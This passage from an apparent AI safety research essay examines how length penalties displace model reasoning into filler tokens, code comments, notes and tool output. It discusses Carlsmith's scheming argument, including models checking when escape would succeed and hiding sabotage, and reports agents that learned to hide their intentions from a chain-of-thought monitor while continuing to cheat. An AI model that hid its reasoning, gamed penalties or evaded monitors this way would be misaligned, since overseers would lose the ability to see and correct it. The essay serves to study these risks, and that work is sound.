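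To test whether the judge was guessing the values from its general knowledge, the researchers changed the lists. In two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, the judge recovered both atomic numbers from the original lists in 82 percent of cases. This fell to 36 percent when the lists contained only numbers, about the same as without a judge. It fell to 39 percent when the words stayed but random numbers replaced the two correct ones. The judge therefore used element names to pick out the right numbers, but it mostly needed those numbers to be in the list. On systems of equations, where the words give no clues, the judge added almost nothing to the 82 percent recovered from the list alone.

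These tasks suit the method because each intermediate value is a number or a name, but a vague plan or a probability may not correspond to any token. The models had not learned to hide anything, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on a model trained to use filler evasively. The method also requires the full activations, which only someone with the model's weights can record.

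### One pass spread over many positions

In the example from the table, the model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243, and subtract 79 to get 164. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the filler might seem to have supplied extra serial steps. Brauer and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3 on such chains without filler, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning, using 500 examples of each.

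Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to give the model more room for the computation it would otherwise do in a single pass, and the result resembles that pass more than a written derivation. The researchers base this on a visual comparison for one task and do not claim that the two processes are fundamentally different.

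This agrees with the theorems discussed earlier, which show that filler tokens allow more parallel work but not longer chains of sequential steps. A chain of four steps can fit into the 61 layers of DeepSeek V3. The problems also included irrelevant variables, and picking out the relevant ones is parallel work that extra positions could help with. Filler tokens should not help on sequences of A5 moves that are far too long for one forward pass.

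### How to test a model for it

The experimenter needs a fixed set of questions that have known intermediate values and that the model can solve at least sometimes without written reasoning. If a question depends on recalling facts, the model has to know them. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues asked the model for each fact separately and kept only the facts it got right at least three times out of four.

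The prompt should close the thinking block and ask for an immediate answer, and the experimenter should check that the model complied. With some word lists as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication dropped to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long responses. The experimenter should count such responses separately, since they don't show whether the model computed anything at the filler positions.

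The next step is to vary the filler's type and its length, for example from 0 to 300 tokens. Testing one short row of dots is not enough, because a model may benefit only from longer filler or from another kind. Trying many combinations will produce some gains by chance, so the experimenter can choose the best filler on half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half. Every condition should use the same questions, so that the experimenter can count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

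Several controls help to explain a gain:

| Condition | Expected accuracy if the model processes the question at the filler positions |
|---|---|
| No filler | The no-CoT baseline |
| Filler after the question | Higher than the baseline |
| The same filler before the question | About the same as the baseline |
| Filler after the question that cannot attend to it | About the same as the baseline |
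| Scrambled filler after the question | Possibly higher than the baseline, but lower than with ordered filler |

The scrambled control is the least reliable, because it depends on disorder being disruptive. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers were sometimes among the better kinds of filler. Blocking attention to the question is a more direct test, but it requires access to the weights.

If accuracy rises and the controls give the expected results, the next step is to test activations. The logit lens can show whether intermediate values appear at the filler positions, and transplants can show whether the answer depends on them. Transplants work best with pairs of questions that differ in only one value, because the experimenter can then predict the answer.

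To judge the effect of a penalty, the experimenter has to run these tests on the penalized model and on one trained the same way without the penalty. Suppose both solve 30 percent of the questions without filler, and with 100 dots the unpenalized model solves 40 percent and the penalized one 55 percent. The penalized model gains 25 points and the other only 10, so training under the penalty has probably improved the model's use of filler positions. If both gain 10 points, the model would have had this ability without the penalty.

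A larger gain does not mean that the penalized model uses filler in its normal work, so the experimenter also has to look for filler in ordinary responses, where it might appear as repeated symbols, needless counting or a restatement of the question. The experimenter can then test whether the wording of a suspicious passage matters by replacing it with dots of the same length. If accuracy stays the same with the dots but falls when the passage is deleted, the model was probably using the token positions for computation.

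### Whether a penalty would favour filler

None of these experiments applied a runtime penalty. The researchers supplied the filler or asked for it, so the results show that some models can compute at filler positions, but they don't show that a penalty would lead models to do so.

A penalty on total length counts a dot like any other token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every thousand tokens lose 0.1, so a hundred dots lose 0.01. If the dots raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent, as the best filler did for DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations, they would score higher on average than an immediate answer. But the model could instead write "2 × 51 − 21 = 81, 3 × 81 − 79 = 164", which takes about 30 tokens and is probably more reliable. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler did not match the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought. A total-length penalty therefore favours written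 steps when the model may write either.

Filler has an advantage only under rules that treat it more leniently than written reasoning. For example, a penalty on reflection words, or on steps that a monitor recognizes as reasoning, would not apply to a row of dots because the penalty depends on what the text contains.

A rule that counts only the tokens a model generates also misses filler in the text the model receives. A developer could add pause tokens or a long row of numbers to every prompt without changing the model's measured length. An agent might also get filler by running a short command that prints a long sequence. The rule would count the command but not its output, which would lie between the question and the answer, where filler can help. This last possibility follows from how such rules count, and none of these studies tested it.

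A model would also have to discover the strategy during training. Large models can already benefit from filler, so they would not need the special examples that Pfau and colleagues' small networks required. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and Kimi K2.5 wrote filler after instructions and worked examples showed it how. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the ability in Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly prefer certain kinds of filler, but neither this nor training on examples produced a benefit that lasted in later tests.

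## Setting a penalty that reduces computation instead of moving it

Work tends to move to the channel where it incurs the smallest penalty, so a developer who wants to reduce total computation has to set the penalties for all channels together.

### Design choices

| Design | Main advantage | Where work can still go |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for every channel | Moving work doesn't pay if the weights are right | Channels that nobody counts or that have too small a weight |
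| Cap every channel | Total computation has a known maximum | Any channel that is still below its cap |
| Limit only the free channel | Easy to add to an existing penalty | Another free channel |
| Give each mode its own weights | Less leakage between modes | The answer, if reasoning there earns more reward |
| Keep one readable channel cheap | People can follow the work that moves | The cheap channel, so total computation may not fall |

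Penalizing the use of every channel is the natural starting point when the aim is to save computation, because moving a step to a wordier channel then raises the penalty.

Caps suit a developer with a fixed budget, but they don't reduce waste on easy problems, where attempts stay below the cap. Their effect also depends on how training treats attempts that exceed the cap. Some developers mask these attempts, or leave them out of training, so the model isn't penalized for them. Cursor kept them in when it trained Composer 2 because masking had shown no benefit in small tests. It also cites another group's finding that masking made outputs grow too quickly.

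Limiting the unpenalized channel can work well when there is only one. TNT's limit on NO-THINK answers suppressed most of the hidden reasoning in them, but an agent with tools could move the same work into code comments. Path-Lock Expert uses separate weights for each mode. This doesn't penalize computation, so it can support a penalty but not replace one.

Whatever its design, the penalty should not lower a response's score for being short. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for responses close to a token budget, so a response could lose points for being too short or too long. With a budget of 500 tokens, the model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. Another run used a budget of 50 tokens for every problem. After about 30,000 examples, the model's responses were mostly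 exactly 50 tokens long, and it had stopped doing useful computation.

Another option is to penalize only the tokens after the first correct answer. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, this penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 40 percent and 2.5 points. Reasoning that leads to the answer is not penalized, so moving it elsewhere would not reduce the penalty. But a model could avoid the penalty by finishing all its checks before it first states the answer, and the response might then be no shorter.

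### How Composer 2's penalty works

Cursor's penalty for Composer 2 comes close to charging for everything. It first combines several kinds of effort into one number, x, which is a weighted sum of

- thinking tokens, tool-calling tokens, tool output tokens and final message tokens
- the number of tool calls
- the number of turns.

Counting tool output means that a command that prints a long row of filler isn't free. Counting calls means that even a very short call adds to x. The penalty is then

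C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, if k is 1 and q is 0.5, the formula simplifies to C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), is the rate at which the penalty grows with effort.

| Effort so far (x) | Total penalty C(x) | Price of a little more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
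| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

The total penalty rises with computation, but each additional unit adds less. Cursor chose this design because people notice extra effort more on an easy task that takes a few tool calls than on a task that takes hundreds. A constant penalty per unit, if high enough to discourage waste on easy tasks, might make the model give up on hard ones.

For work that x counts, k and q affect how much the model does but not where it does it. C rises whenever x rises, so the model does best to do a given amount of work with the smallest possible x. Only the weights determine which channel that favours.

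The curve does matter if a channel is missing from x. Suppose each unit of work adds 1 to x when done in the thinking block. The model could instead do the work in an uncounted channel, where each unit lowers the reward by 0.3 for another reason, such as making the code harder to read. A task that needs 8 units would lower the reward by 4 in the thinking block but only 2.4 in the other channel, so the work moves. For a task that needs 99 units, the reductions are 18 and 29.7, so the work stays in the thinking block. The work moves only on tasks that need fewer than about 31 units, so a developer who checked only long tasks would miss the displacement.

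### What a wrong weight does

Suppose 1,000 thinking tokens add 1 to x, and 1,000 tool-calling tokens add 0.25. An agent needs 4,000 thinking tokens to do its reasoning. Writing the same reasoning in code comments takes 6,000 tool-calling tokens, because the agent has to fit it around the code. The rest of the agent's work adds 4 to x.

| Where the agent reasons | Tokens of reasoning | x | Penalty |
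|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking block | 4,000 | 8.0 | 4.00 |
| Comments, with a weight of 0.25 | 6,000 | 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Comments, with a weight of 1 | 6,000 | 10.0 | 4.63 |

With the low weight, the agent lowers its penalty by writing 2,000 more tokens. Reasoning in comments takes 1.5 times as many tokens as reasoning in the thinking section, so it incurs a lower penalty whenever the comment weight is below two thirds of the thinking weight. Developers rarely know the token ratio in advance, so equal weights for all the text a model writes are a safer first choice. Equal weights also match the computation more closely, because each written token takes one forward pass.

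Even with good weights, x leaves out the running time of programs that the agent calls. A developer could add that time to x, along with the tokens used by any other models the agent calls.

Stored results need a different correction, because the work happened in an earlier episode. One solution is to divide the tokens used to produce a note among the episodes that use it. In the earlier example, an agent used 6,200 tokens to produce a note and 4,200 in each later episode that used it. If ten episodes use the note, each should count as 4,820 tokens (4,200 + 620). If only one does, it should count as 10,400, slightly more than the 10,000 it would have used without notes.

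### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent with a penalty on thinking tokens. The thinking block has shrunk by two thirds and accuracy has barely changed. To find out how much computation the penalty saved, the developer trains a second copy in the same way but without the penalty, and runs both on the same 1,000 tasks. The numbers here are invented.

| Average per task | No penalty | Penalty on thinking | Difference |
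|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking block | 6,000 | 2,000 | −4,000 |
| Final answer | 600 | 1,400 | +800 |
| Code comments | 200 | 1,600 | +1,400 |
| Executable code | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Stored notes | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| **All written tokens** | **7,900** | **6,300** | **−1,600** |
| Tool output tokens | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Running time of programs | 2 s | 2 s | 0 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 77% | −1 point |
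| Accuracy without written reasoning | 22% | 22% | 0 |

Total written tokens fell by 20 percent (1,600 of 7,900), not 67 percent. With 1,000 tasks, a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

The other channels grew by 2,400 tokens while the thinking block shrank by 4,000, so at most 60 percent of the lost thinking moved. This is an upper limit because some of the new text may not be reasoning. The developer finds that 400 of the 800 extra tokens in the final answer come after the result and only explain it. Excluding them lowers the limit to 2,000 out of 4,000, or 50 percent.

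**Does the new text improve accuracy?** The developer deletes the suspicious comments while the agent is working and has it regenerate the rest of each call without them. Accuracy falls from 77 to 68 percent, while deleting ordinary comments of the same length lowers it only to 76. Stopping the final answer before the extra steps also lowers accuracy, by more than it does in the unpenalized copy. The developer does not test the small increases in code and notes, so the displaced share is between 45 percent (1,800 tokens) and 50 percent.

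About half of the lost thinking did not reappear anywhere and was probably waste. The penalized copy is no better than the unpenalized one at answering without written reasoning, so there is no sign that it does more computation in each forward pass. Both copies also solve 61 percent of a set of unfamiliar tasks, so there is no sign that the penalized copy relies on brittle shortcuts.

The penalty saved tokens, but far fewer than the thinking block suggests, because nearly half of the reasoning it removed from that block moved to other channels. The developer then trains a third copy, applying the same penalty to all written tokens. This works better, but would look worse if the developer measured only the thinking block, which averages 3,400 tokens. The other channels are no larger than the unpenalized copy's, and the total is 5,300 tokens, 33 percent below that copy's, with 77 percent accuracy.

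A real audit should repeat each kind of training several times, since two runs with the same settings can also produce models that write in different places.

### Why equal token counts can hide unequal computation

The audit compares copies of one model, so a written token takes about the same computation in each. This doesn't hold across models. Composer 2 uses roughly 64 billion operations per token, so it needs about 640 trillion to write 10,000 tokens. A model with a quarter as many active parameters could write three times as many tokens with 480 trillion operations.

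Cursor compares models by the median price of running a task because it does not know how much computation other companies' models use. It likewise notes that price is an imperfect substitute, since it also reflects profit margins and how efficiently a company runs its hardware.

Computation per token also depends on a model's architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which apply some layers more than once per token. A model that ran half of its layers twice would do about 50 percent more computation per token, with no change in its token count. If a model could choose the number of loops, a length penalty would favour more loops and fewer tokens, so the developer would also need a ponder cost.

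A short output can follow from substantial computation, as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows. The paper tested Astra on tasks that it had to answer with a single token, to estimate how long a task it can do without written reasoning. Astra did so well on ten of the shorter benchmarks that they no longer gave useful information. The researchers had no suitable longer tasks, so they added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The resulting estimate is therefore very rough, but Astra's results on the real benchmarks don't depend on that assumption.

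### Whether displacement defeats the safety argument

Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a time penalty would favour networks that search less at runtime. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies a related argument to scheming. A scheming model performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. It has to work out that good performance serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether an attempt to escape human control would succeed. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. A model that just tries to do the task needs none of this reasoning, so a speed prior should favour it.

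Carlsmith roughly estimates the difference by imagining a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to perform well takes at least ten steps, that decision uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. A schemer's goal might be slightly simpler, which he estimates would save at most 0.0001 percent of the network's parameters. He guesses that the loss of speed matters more, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

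Displacement is a serious problem for this argument. Carlsmith himself notes that the estimate may not apply to a model with memory, which need not make the same decision every time. If a model stores its conclusion and uses it 1,000 times, the ten steps of reasoning make up 0.0001 percent of its computation, no more than the estimated saving in parameters. The model could also do this reasoning in parallel with useful work, adding no time.

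The checks on whether now is a good time to escape are harder to avoid, because their conclusions soon go out of date. Carlsmith therefore expects these checks to take more computation than the original decision, especially if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it.

A length penalty is a particularly poor way to apply a speed prior. It penalizes reasoning that people can read, while the ten steps in Carlsmith's example could happen within a forward pass without penalty. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a reply to Carlsmith, argues that dangerous scheming probably takes more serial steps than one pass of a current model allows. If so, a transformer would have to write down at least some of the reasoning behind it.

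But even written scheming might incur too small a penalty to matter. Suppose a model begins its reasoning with 50 tokens about why it should perform well. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty with α at 0.2, this lowers the reward of a correct response of average length by about 0.005 if the standard deviation of length is 500 tokens, and by 0.0005 if it is 5,000. A wrong answer, by comparison, loses the whole reward. Normalizing the rewards, as GRPO does, can increase the effect of those 50 tokens, but it also increases the effect of every other difference in length between responses.

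The reply similarly gives a 75 percent chance that if a model began with a short scheming passage in its reasoning, training like that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would not remove it, even with a mild length penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model that learned mainly through rewards for correct answers. According to the reply, such training would likely be too insensitive to small savings, and the model would be too unlikely to try responses without the passage. Carlsmith calls this insensitivity "slack" and agrees that a difference of 0.1 percent could be lost in the noise.

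### Moving thought into readable text

Displacement can also help oversight if the computation moves somewhere people can read it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* discusses using smaller models that write longer reasoning. Because these models can do less in each forward pass, they would have to write down more of their reasoning, which leaves less room for hidden deception. The paper describes the poor scaling of reinforcement learning as a central problem with this idea.

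A developer could pursue the same aim by weighting the penalty more heavily for internal updates and stored notes that people can't interpret than for plain text in the thinking block. This gives up some efficiency and conflicts with an ordinary length penalty, which penalizes the most readable channel. Carlsmith mentions both limits on computation and readable scratchpads as ways to make scheming harder, but a penalty on the scratchpad would discourage the model from using it.

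This approach depends on the text remaining informative, and the clearest danger to that is penalizing what the reasoning contains. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that strongly training agents against a monitor that reads their chain of thought taught them to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. The researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some performance to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

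Penalizing only the output does not fully avoid this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways such a penalty can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The researchers' post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that their two countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three settings without making the models worse at the task.

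These experiments concern the content of text, not its length, but they are another reason to count tokens instead of judging what they contain.

The evidence on length itself is mixed but not alarming so far. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that penalized models more often gave a misleading hint as the reason for their answer. It also asked the models directly whether they had relied on the hint. When its original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the unpenalized one to answer yes. It was also more likely to answer yes when it read the unpenalized model's reasoning, so the difference did not come only from the text it was judging.

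This trend may not continue with greater compression. Faithfulness was highest for responses of intermediate length, and the peak stayed at about the same length after training. The researchers note that a stronger penalty could shorten responses below that length and make them less faithful. They could not test this, because shortening the reasoning much further made the models worse at their tasks.

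*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes token-budget experiments meant to produce reasoning that was compressed, useful and illegible. The researchers found no good examples. Very small budgets mostly led to guessing. In one run with gradually shrinking budgets, the model planned its calculations in the thinking block and carried them out in the answer. Its text stayed generally legible, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent.

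That run looks like displacement, but a penalty on thinking can't explain it, because the budget covered the whole response. The prompt may have led the model to calculate elsewhere by telling it to finish its "thinking process" near the budget, but this is hard to tell without a run that used a different prompt.

A penalty that shortens reasoning might also give a model more control over what it reveals. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that models have less control over their written reasoning when they use more computation at runtime and when problems are harder. But the study did not test penalties, and it also found that control falls with more reinforcement learning. Training with a penalty might therefore increase control by shortening the reasoning and decrease it by adding reinforcement learning.

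Results from commercial models provide little evidence on these questions because developers change many things at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not give a cause. Open-weight models are not much more informative because, according to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, many of their developers do not say how much pressure their training puts on the chain of thought.

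### What a price can still discourage

A runtime penalty can reduce deliberation even if the model has other places to do it. If those alternatives are less efficient or are also penalized, some of the computation disappears instead of moving, as it did in the audit. Reasoning that doesn't help with the task should go first, because removing it lowers the penalty without losing any reward. This includes a schemer's deliberation about its long-term goal, unless that deliberation is also what makes the model perform well.

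How much this helps depends on slack. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, but notes that this could make them less competitive. He also reports that Hubinger later became pessimistic about speed as a safeguard, because developers keep building larger models, which have more computation available and so can run simple algorithms for longer.

The reply to Carlsmith suggests that training a model to behave well when it has little room to think may also make it behave well when it has more, because the same weights produce its short answers and its long reasoning. The thinking-leakage experiments show that behaviour can pass between modes, although they concern reasoning style, not goals. If good behaviour does carry over, some of the safety benefit would survive displacement, because it wouldn't depend on keeping the model's reasoning short.

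Extending the experiment in the reply's prediction could test both ideas. Researchers would train copies of a model to begin their reasoning with a short scheming passage, then continue training with penalties of several sizes, including zero. The penalty would cover only the thinking block in some copies and every channel in others. If the passage moves to notes or comments under the narrower penalty and disappears only under the broader one, displacement defeats the speed prior. If the passage stays in the thinking block under both, the penalty is too weak to remove it, and closing the other channels would not help.
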